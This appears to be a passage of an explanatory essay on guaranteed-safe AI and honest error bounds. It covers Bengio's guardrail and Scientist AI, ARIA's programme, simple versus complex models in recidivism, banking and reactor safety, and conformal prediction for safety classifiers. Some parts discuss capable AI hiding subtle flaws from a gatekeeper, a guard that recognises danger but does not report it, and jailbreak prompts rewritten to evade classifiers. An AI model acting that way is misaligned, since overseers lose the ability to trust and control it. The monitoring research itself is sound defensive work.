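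The weighted average is 2.7 percent, which would be far too low if C were true. Bengio and colleagues instead go down the list and keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight up to and including that theory. The limit is the highest probability of harm among the theories they keep. With α = 0.1, they keep only A and B, and the limit is 2 percent. Lowering α to 0.02 adds C and raises the limit to 30 percent, and lowering it to 0.005 adds D and raises the limit to 90 percent.

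They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the limit holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Misleading data can make the true theory look unlikely, but the probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Unless its weight falls that far, the true theory stays on the list, and the limit can't be lower than its prediction. This works even if conditions change over time, as long as the true theory describes how they change. For independent observations from a fixed source, a single cautious theory is enough once there is sufficient data, though the proof doesn't establish how much data is needed.

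Both results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior weight above zero, that the computer can calculate the weights, and that the theories contain a suitable definition of harm. If D is the true theory and nobody thought of it, the limit in the example can't exceed 30 percent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated row of ten slot machines that explode when the payout is too high. The payouts depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weights. A 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but won little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the player often died. Values in between did about as well as the weighted average.

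This result is discouraging because the game was so simple and the true theory was certain to be on the list. Greenblatt raised the same concern in his discussion with Skalse, saying that a system that has to satisfy a million theories may never be able to act. Skalse replied that theories can disagree about most things and still agree on what matters. For example, nearly every plausible floor plan for a random building includes a door, even though nobody can guess the plan itself. Bengio and colleagues also want to work with partial theories, and they list this and overcaution among six open problems.

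Greenblatt also questioned what the Bayesian method adds. He argued that if the theories are neural networks, a large collection of them may make the same mistakes as a single network. Skalse thought the method might still help, because ordinary networks tend to settle on one pattern in their training data and apply it overconfidently in new situations. For example, a network trained to recognise types of tank may instead learn to tell day from night. Skalse accepted that the benefits remain speculative until there is a concrete algorithm.

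### LawZero's attempt to build an honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio now pursues this idea at LawZero, a research organisation he founded. Its main project is the Scientist AI, which LawZero describes as a highly intelligent system that makes predictions but has no goals or preferences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's actions are to cause harm and blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The guardrail would be a large neural network. LawZero thus accepts that a guardrail may need to be highly intelligent, and tries to make it trustworthy without requiring it to be simple.

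Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument that a disinterested AI predictor would rarely be dangerous, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to train it on data that separates facts from claims, so that "the drug works" becomes "this author wrote that the drug works" unless someone has measured the drug's effect. They also rule out any training that rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They argue that a predictor trained without such rewards has no direct incentive to influence events.

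Their theorem concerns predictors that remain dangerous even with the guardrail in place, because they underestimate harm and let too much of it through. It limits the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the ideal Bayesian one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase a band's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

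The proof takes only a few lines, and its conclusion depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. For example, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that can cause serious harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share of dangerous predictors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

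They present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the errors of a neural network are often related. A predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery could approve all 10,000 messages because of one mistake, so the share might be much closer to one in a hundred. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

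The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data. It measures harm by the judgement of the ideal Bayesian predictor, which may have missed a hazard, and it assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a network to reveal everything it knows. Greenblatt considers this the central difficulty, because a guard that recognises a danger but doesn't report it offers no protection.

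The 2026 paper contains no experiments with a trained Scientist AI, so the main evidence is still to come. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest practical test of Guaranteed Safe AI was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

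In November 2025, the agency dropped the main phase of the programme's machine-learning work, which would have paid a team to develop AI that could use the new verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. He said his conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged" and proposed a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

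A new programme thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that it moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for modelling and verification. She also considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its tools should still handle Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Possible later applications include energy and transport systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

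ARIA changed course before anyone had built a gatekeeper for an advanced AI and tested it, so none of this is evidence that gatekeepers fail. The reason for dropping the machine-learning work even supports part of the original plan, because verification takes much less work if general-purpose models can write formal models and proofs. But the same progress makes Greenblatt's objection more pressing, since a more capable AI can also hide subtler flaws. The lower expectation of consensus is a judgement about politics, but it matters for safety because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a developer who doesn't use it.

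Cybersecurity is a favourable place to start, because many of the variables in a software specification are inside the computer. Ammann points to an earlier US military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. A verified firewall would support Skalse's view that a narrow model can be used to prove something useful about a complex system. It would give little evidence about whether a model can be used to limit the harm from an AI that advises a government or persuades voters, where Greenblatt's objection is strongest.

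## Does a simple model give up accuracy that safety needs?

In the braking example, the car brakes 16 m earlier with the crude formula than it would with the network, which makes the ride slightly less comfortable. In other settings, a less accurate model can kill people even if its error bound is honest. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need intensive care. A neural network recognises 85 percent of the patients whose condition is about to worsen, and a simple score recognises 80 percent with the same number of false alarms. If the hospital chooses the score, it will miss 50 more of every thousand patients who are about to get worse, even if it knows the score's exact miss rate.

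How often simple models lose that much accuracy is an empirical question. Researchers in some fields have compared simple and complex models for decades, usually without error bounds, and the results vary a lot by field.

### Predicting what people will do

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accurate models are necessarily hard to understand. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with easily understood columns, such as a person's age or number of arrests. When such data is well prepared, she argues, neural networks and boosted trees (large collections of decision trees that correct one another's errors) often do no better than much simpler models.

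Her explanation is that many different models fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and if this collection of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. She also argues that readable models help people improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models' results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin.

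The best-known test of the claim involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error. The program discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list so far. It therefore ends with a proof that no other list made from the same conditions has a better score on the training data. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it typically found this list:

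- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On ten held-out test sets, such lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. The difference is negligible, since accuracy varied by about 1.8 points from one test set to the next. Eight other methods, including random forests and support vector machines, did not differ significantly from the lists in accuracy.

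Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), where a linear model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS. They also asked 400 people online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later paper that revisits the experiment, reports that these people were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent.

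The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected to the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It says that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid mention, because most of the questionnaire measures a defendant's needs. This affects Rudin's argument that if clerks mistype 1 percent of more than 130 answers, most questionnaires contain an error. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 73 percent for 130 answers but only 6 percent for six. The company also complains that nobody had validated the two-input model on outside data. A model with two inputs has little room to overfit thousands of cases, and Angelino and colleagues did use held-out defendants, but those defendants all came from the same county.

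Matching COMPAS is a low bar, since every method was wrong about roughly one defendant in three. Angelino and colleagues accept that current justice data doesn't allow highly accurate predictions. A complex model can't find patterns that the data doesn't contain, so a simple one loses no accuracy. COMPAS is also a poor stand-in for modern AI. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret.

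Much stronger methods for tables have appeared since. TabPFN is a family of neural networks that learn from large collections of artificial datasets and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) contrasts their opacity with the clearer reasoning of traditional models. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a comparison of about 40 methods for tables. These are four of them:

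| Method | Share of comparisons with other methods won | How far the best method's error is below this method's, on average |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.6 | 56% | 20% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 56% | 21% |
| Linear models, tuned and combined | 29% | 31% |
| Linear models, default settings | 20% | 35% |

Very roughly, the best linear models make errors a sixth larger than TabPFN-2.6's. In the same comparison, they are 226 points behind it on the Elo scale used in chess, which means they should lose to it on nearly four datasets out of five. In a separate ranking of 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the newer TabPFN-3.5 is 282 points ahead of TabPFN-2.6, so the gap has probably grown.

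Results for single datasets are less uniform. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) scores methods by how often they rank a random positive case above a random negative one. On a small breast cancer dataset, logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.852. It beat three methods based on decision trees but not a version of the TabPFN network, which scored 0.886. On another small dataset, logistic regression scored 1.000 and the same network scored 0.976. The newest networks don't always beat older complex methods either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than boosted trees on data about diabetes and heart disease but worse on two large hospital databases, MIMIC and eICU.

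Other simple models can also be more accurate than linear ones. The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model, so people can inspect the effect of each input separately. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) rates it as competitive with boosted trees, though the benchmark comes from the documentation of the software that includes the method. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into classes. Neither comparison includes TabPFN, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a well-chosen simple model gives up compared with the newest networks.

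A designer can measure how much accuracy a simple model gives up on a particular task by training a simple model and an opaque one on the same data. Rudin proposes a law that would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable models. Such a report would have shown almost no loss for recidivism prediction, but it would show a real loss for many other tabular datasets today. The organisation would have to justify its choice in either case.

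### Images and language

Photographs and text, unlike tables, have no columns with a fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a bird in one photograph and the sky in the next, and the word "not" can reverse the meaning of the words after it. Simple rules about single pixels or words are therefore far less accurate than neural networks.

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks neural networks can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

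This helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't provide the kind of simple model that the first position needs. People can read the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities, and its errors are hard to bound. The networks described earlier, which engineers train to be easier to verify, lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy even on small photographs. A system that has to recognise pedestrians or understand instructions usually can't do its task without an opaque model.

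### Predicting which banks will fail

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders do. Regulators use two main ratios to judge whether a bank has enough capital. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by the sum of the assets, each weighted by its risk.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, made up of $60 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of 0 and $40 billion of business loans with a risk weight of 100 percent. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent and its risk-weighted ratio is 4/40 = 10 percent. A second bank with the same capital and $100 billion of business loans has 4 percent for both ratios. The two banks have the same leverage ratio, although the second is clearly riskier.

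Two Bank of England economists nevertheless argued that the cruder ratio is often the better warning. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, describe how the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. The risk weights of a large bank could by then depend on several million estimated numbers. They tested which ratio, measured before the financial crisis, predicted the failures that followed:

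| Banks | Failures | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 worldwide, each with over $100 billion of assets | 37 | no significant link to failure | significantly lower in banks that failed |
| About 8,500 in the US, mostly small | 442 | significantly lower in banks that failed | no significant link to failure |

Among the large banks, those that failed or were rescued by governments had an average leverage ratio 1.2 percentage points lower than the rest. All 37 failures come from a single crisis, in which banks failed partly because other banks did, so they provide less evidence than 37 independent failures would.

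### Why ignoring information can help

The usual explanation splits a model's average squared error into three parts. The first is the square of its bias, the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The second is its variance, or how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. The third is noise that no model can remove. Simple models tend to have more bias and less variance than complex ones.

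Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the yearly loss rates of 20 types of loan. The true rates typically differ from their overall average by 1 percentage point, and random events typically move a recorded rate by 5 points, independently for each type and year. With n years of data, the regulator can estimate each rate separately, with an average squared error of 25/n, or use the overall average for every type. The overall average ignores the differences between types, which adds 1 to the average squared error, but it draws on 20 times as much data, so the total is 1 + 25/(20n).

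With five years of data, the separate estimates have an error of 5, while the overall average has an error of only 1.25. The separate estimates become more accurate than the average after 24 years of data. Haldane and Madouros say that banks typically estimate credit risk from 20 to 30 years of data and market risk from less than five years.

They also tested this effect on the small US banks, predicting failure from five standard indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted this model to random samples of 100 banks and tested it on others, it did worse than any single indicator and worse than giving every bank the same probability of failure. About 5 percent of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contained only about five failures from which to estimate five weights. With samples of 1,000 banks, the five-indicator model did better than the constant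 probability but still worse than liquidity alone.

One simulation generated share prices from a known formula and fitted simpler and more complex versions of that formula to them. With less than about two years of daily data, the simplest version predicted future price swings better than the true formula, because the true formula has more numbers to estimate. The true formula needed about 400 years of data to overtake it.

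TabPFN has far more parameters than any of these models but ranks near the top even on small tables, so these results do not show that neural networks need centuries of data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists 36 TabArena datasets with 500 to 10,000 training cases, and TabPFN-3.5 and its slower variant both rank in the top three on them. These networks have already learned from artificial tables what patterns to expect, so they don't have to estimate everything from the new data. This helps only if the new problem resembles the artificial ones. Even the smallest of the 36 datasets has many more cases than anyone has for banking crises or disasters caused by advanced AI.

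### When people exploit the simple rule

A leverage ratio may also stop working once regulators enforce it. If they require at least 4 percent, the bank with $60 billion of government bonds can swap them for business loans, which earn more interest. Its leverage ratio stays at 4 percent, but the bank becomes much riskier. The Clearing House, a trade group for large banks, writes in American Banker that the ratio's core problem is that it treats deposits at the central bank and risky corporate loans alike.

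Banks can game risk weights in a different way, by buying assets whose weights understate their risk. A Cato Institute commentary says banks did this on a large scale, so the regulators' measure missed most of the risk they took. A complicated rule with many weights gives banks more opportunities to do this than a simple one.

Haldane and Madouros recommend giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio equal standing. The bank that swaps its bonds for loans keeps the same leverage ratio, but its risk-weighted ratio falls from 10 to 4 percent. A bank that hides risk in assets with low weights can grow only until it reaches the leverage limit. Each ratio limits the most obvious way of exploiting the other, though a bank can still pick the riskiest assets within each weight.

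Exploitation may also explain why the leverage ratio failed to predict the collapse of small US banks. These banks already had to meet a leverage requirement before the crisis, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. Haldane and Madouros consider both this explanation and the possibility that small banks' risks are easier to estimate, but their data can't show which is right. Many of the large banks had less reason to manipulate the ratio because there was no international leverage requirement at the time. A measure that predicts failures accurately when no one enforces it may become less accurate once it is enforced.

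Using the simple rule also means choosing how many false alarms to accept. According to Haldane and Madouros, guarding the largest banks against failure in the crisis would have required a leverage ratio above 7 percent, while about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. The Basel accord of 2010 set the minimum at 3 percent, at which a 3 percent fall in the value of a bank's assets wipes out its capital.

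### From pessimistic to realistic reactor calculations

Nuclear regulators started with a deliberately crude calculation and later allowed a more accurate one. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, the cooling water escapes while radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. The emergency cooling system has to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F, about 1,200 °C. Engineers have to calculate how hot the tubes would get because they can't test it by breaking pipes in a working power station.

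In the 1970s, when engineers knew little about how emergency cooling would perform, US rules known as Appendix K required pessimistic assumptions in the calculation. By 1988, a large research programme had shown that actual temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore began to accept realistic models, usually called best-estimate models, if operators also estimated the uncertainty and showed that the reactor would very probably stay within the limits (Federal Register, 1988). An NRC advisory committee noted that the limits themselves would stay the same.

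The pessimistic method restricted how some reactors could run and made electricity more expensive. The NRC also argued that excessive caution can harm safety, because inaccurate calculations may lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, and the money spent on it would do more good elsewhere. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, regulators had already asked for more realistic models of small breaks, which are more likely than large ones.

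Operators could use the recovered margin to produce more power. NRC staff studied a 5 percent increase, or 50 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and found the added risk negligible. One commissioner asked whether the rule should prohibit any increase until the NRC had resolved all outstanding safety issues, but the Commission decided against it. A member of the public objected that the change served only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that margins exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty decreases.

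The old method was less rigorous than its reputation suggests. One of its approved formulas could overestimate how well the fuel loses heat, which makes the calculated temperature too low. The NRC let operators keep the formula in models it had already approved, because the other assumptions were pessimistic enough to keep the overall result on the safe side. That permission ends if changes to a model lower the calculated temperature by 50 °F (28 °C) or more. The NRC's judgement was reasonable, but a worst-case bound would require every step to be provably safe. The reactor maker Combustion Engineering had pointed out in *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* that nobody had measured how pessimistic the official model was.

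The NRC also requires operators to add up the sizes of the errors in a model, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the net change is only 10 °F, but the total for reporting is 70 °F. Operators must report any total above 50 °F within 30 days, because two large errors cast doubt on the model even if they offset each other.

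### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic model needs a stated uncertainty, but the draft rule did not say how much caution it required, which an internal NRC memo called "a fatal flaw." In the final rule, the NRC accepted the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95 percent of possible outcomes stay below, but did not prescribe a method for estimating it.

Many engineers use a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run the simulation n times, each time drawing all uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break and the initial power, at random from their estimated distributions. They then take the highest temperature from the runs.

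Each run has a 95 percent chance of staying below the true 95th percentile. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n stay below it is 0.95ⁿ. The highest result therefore reaches or exceeds the 95th percentile with a probability of

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 94.9 percent for 58 runs and 95.2 percent for 59, so engineers who want 95 percent confidence need 59 runs. They need the same number for five uncertain inputs as for fifty, whereas splitting every input range into pieces, as in interval arithmetic, soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. The argument is similar to the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, but it also limits the risk of an unlucky sample.

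The highest of 59 results depends on a single run and is often well above the 95th percentile. With 93 runs, engineers can use the second-highest result at the same confidence, which usually gives a steadier and somewhat lower estimate. Rarer outcomes need many more runs, with 2,995 needed to exceed the 99.9th percentile with 95 percent confidence.

The formula covers only the uncertainty that the engineers put into the simulation. If the program underestimates every temperature by 100 degrees, the highest of the 59 results will also be 100 degrees too low. The new method is therefore credible because of the same experiments that showed how pessimistic the old one was. Best-estimate models use known physics that engineers can check part by part, so their success provides little evidence about opaque neural networks.

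The 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit applies only after a major pipe has broken. That chance would be unacceptable for something as frequent as braking a car, but if a major pipe broke once in 100,000 years of operation, for example, a reactor would exceed the limit once in two million years. The NRC considered large breaks so unlikely that the choice between the two methods hardly affects the risk to the public.

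Operators could keep using the pessimistic method in Appendix K, and most evaluations of emergency cooling still relied on it in 1999 (NRC, 1999). It was still part of the regulations in August 2026 (eCFR, *Appendix K to Part 50*). A more accurate calculation has little benefit for a reactor that stays below 2,200 °F even under pessimistic assumptions, unless its owner wants to run it at higher power.

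## Do the error bounds stay honest when conditions change?

Wilks's 59 runs cover only the errors that engineers put into the simulation. Other error bounds also leave something out, because their author didn't think of it or the data didn't contain it. Physics has a long record of how much this matters, because physicists publish error bars with their measurements and others later remeasure the same quantities.

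### How often experts' error bars are too narrow

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; reprint of a 1986 study) examined the recommended values of constants such as the speed of light. The stated uncertainties shrank over the years, but new values often fell outside the earlier ranges. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today. Because the measurements agreed with one another, the experimenters could not tell from their results that the value was wrong.

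Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, studied 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²). For example, if one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 110 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is 5 and the results differ by two uncertainties. If the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the stated uncertainties were right, 4.6 percent of pairs would differ by more than that. The actual figures were much higher:

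| Measurements | Pairs that differ by more than 2 uncertainties | Pairs that differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical studies | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| The same sample measured by several laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Widening every error bar by a fixed factor only partly solves the problem, because very large errors are common. For the physical constants, 7.8 percent of pairs differ by more than five uncertainties and 2.9 percent by more than ten. Doubling the limit from five to ten therefore leaves more than a third of the misses, whereas it would remove almost all of them if the errors followed a normal distribution.

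One cause is that laboratories often estimate their errors from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions, as Youden (1961) points out in *Systematic errors in physical constants*. Such a series shows how much the results scatter, but it can't reveal an error that affects every observation equally.

Bailey gives several examples of such errors. In 1996, Germany's national metrology institute reported a gravitational constant 50 uncertainties away from the accepted value, and the cause, a false assumption about one part of the apparatus, took eight years to find. At an American institute, a ring that held radioactive samples slowly slipped over 35 years and distorted several measured half-lives. At the LEP particle collider, electric currents from nearby trains changed the magnetic field, an effect nobody thought of in the first five years.

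Researchers look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions, and they are more likely to find large errors than small ones. But the repetitions usually share people, instruments and methods. Bailey shows that if only a few checks are independent, enough large errors survive to produce roughly the pattern in the table. Leaving out results from before 2000 makes little difference in most fields, so careless work in the past doesn't explain the pattern.

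### When the new cases differ from the calibration set

Conformal prediction bases its error bounds on a model's measured errors, whatever their cause, so nobody has to list the sources of error. Its guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails when conditions change.

Suppose the braking network's 90 percent ranges miss the true distance in 5 percent of dry stops and 55 percent of wet ones. If a tenth of the calibration stops were wet, the ranges miss in 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 percent of stops, which is the intended rate. In November, when half of all stops are wet, the ranges miss in 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 55 = 30 percent, even though the network and its accuracy on each kind of road haven't changed.

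If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can correct the ranges before any new errors occur. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that gives more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. Wet stops are now five times as common as in the calibration set, so each wet calibration stop counts as 5. Dry stops have fallen from nine tenths to half of the total, so each dry calibration stop counts as 5/9. With 900 dry and 100 wet calibration stops, the total weight is 500 + 500 = 1,000.

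The engineer then looks for a margin such that the stops with larger errors carry only a tenth of this weight. If 9 dry and 19 wet stops had errors above 4 m, their combined weight is 9 × 5/9 + 19 × 5 = 100, so a margin of 4 m restores 90 percent coverage. The exact version also allows for the weight of the new stop.

Reweighting corrects only for a change in how often each situation occurs. If worn tyres make the network's errors on wet roads larger, no weighting of the old errors can show the increase. Reweighting also can't account for icy roads if the calibration set contains no icy stops. Language models face similar problems. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage fell from 90 percent to 74 percent when a model's context changed.

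The right weights are also hard to find when nobody knows what has changed. A common approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derive the weights from its outputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four models that screen prompts for harmful requests. Because these models represent each prompt by 768 to 4,096 numbers and there were only a few hundred prompts, the second classifier could usually separate old from new perfectly. It scored all calibration prompts as equally unlike the new ones, so they all got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had almost no effect. This happened with three of the four models, without any error message.

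Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers solved the problem in one set of tests with real jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for the model Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma, close to the 90 percent target. With 128 numbers, the weights became useless again. The coverage figures are only a rough guide, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so more than the mix of inputs had changed.

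### Adjusting the range after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, works without knowing what has changed. It widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, restate its update rule:

a(k+1) = a(k) + γ × (α − e(k))

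Here α is the permitted share of misses and γ is the step size. The value of e(k) is 1 if range number k missed the truth and 0 otherwise. The adjustable setting a(k) determines the width of the range, which is just large enough to cover a share 1 − a(k) of past errors. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each success raises a by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.045:

| Stop | a | Share of past errors covered | Result | Next a |
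|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | success | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | success | 0.020 |

If the fourth range had also missed, a would have fallen to −0.030. When a is zero or below, the system can only report "any distance", and it would have done so for the next seven stops.

These unlimited ranges make the guarantee possible. Adding up the updates over T stops gives

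number of misses = αT + (a(1) − a(T+1))/γ

Because an unlimited range can't miss, a never falls below −0.045. Over 1,000 stops, there can therefore be at most 102 misses, since 100 + 0.145/0.05 = 102.9. This holds for any sequence of stops, even if an opponent picks the roads.

However, the guarantee is an average over time. During a mild summer, a may rise to 0.5 if a range that covers only half of past errors is enough. When the first snow falls, the ranges could then miss twelve times in a row before becoming unlimited. The rule cannot widen the range before the first miss.

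The rule also treats all misses alike, whether the car stops a centimetre too late or ten metres. Wu and colleagues replace e(k) with e(k) × (1 + βc), where c is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets its weight. With β = 4, a miss that does half the maximum harm counts as 3 and lowers a by 0.145 instead of 0.045. They prove that the system violates its safety limits in at most a share α of steps in the long run, and that the average harm is at most α/β. The proof assumes that the system always has an action that meets its safety condition, such as emergency braking.

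They tested this in simulations in which better task performance brought the system closer to its safety limits. In one, MountainCar, with α set to 0.1, the share of steps outside the limits fell from 5.98 percent under the ordinary rule to 1.53 percent under the new one, with slightly worse task performance. In another, the system's behaviour changed during the run. The ordinary rule led to ten violations before it recovered, while the new rule led to one and adapted only after it.

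### Asking for a few correct answers

Both versions of the rule require feedback after each prediction on whether the true value fell outside the range. A car can measure its stopping distance, but when a safety classifier lets a harmful prompt through, usually nobody reports the mistake. Joar Skalse, who defended Guaranteed Safe AI against Greenblatt's objections, studies this case with Pona and colleagues in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026).

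For each case, the system either gives a set of possible answers or asks someone for the correct answer. It asks at random, with probability 1/T^(1/3) for T cases, which is 10 percent for a thousand cases and 1 percent for a million. It gets no feedback on whether the sets it gives are right.

The system chooses between several cut-offs for how probable an answer must be to enter the set. Whenever it receives a correct answer, it adds weight to the cut-offs that would have included that answer, with a bonus for stricter ones because they give smaller sets. It then picks cut-offs at random, favouring those with more weight. Because the questions are random, they give an unbiased picture of all the cases, including those where nobody checked the answer.

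With M cut-offs and a chosen level β, the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3)

With six cut-offs and a million cases, the second term is 3.7 percentage points, so a β of 90 percent guarantees 86.3 percent. With 8,000 cases, the same β guarantees only 71.6 percent. The guarantee holds however conditions change, as long as the sequence of cases doesn't depend on the system's answers. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a prompt after seeing the system block it.

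In one test, a classifier sorted prompts into one safe category and 13 risk categories. Its accuracy fell from 78.5 percent on ordinary prompts to 59.1 percent on versions rewritten to evade it. With β at 75 percent and 64 cut-offs, coverage on the rewritten prompts was 72.1 percent, and the system requested the correct answer in about 5 percent of cases. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given the correct answer in every case, achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

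The change in conditions made the sets larger, with three categories on average. The stated coverage may still hold when a set contains "safe" and two kinds of risk, but the system can't use that set to decide whether to block the prompt.

### Detecting a change without correct answers

A monitor can also look for changes in a classifier's scores, which are available without labels. Leong compares the latest 100 scores with 100 from the start of the stream. If 10 percent of the old scores and 45 percent of the new ones are above 0.3, the gap at 0.3 is 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap at any score exceeds a limit, which Leong set using streams without a change.

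The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 simulated runs. In 13 percent of runs, it also raised a false alarm, either before the change or in a parallel stream with no change. In the remaining runs with this window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

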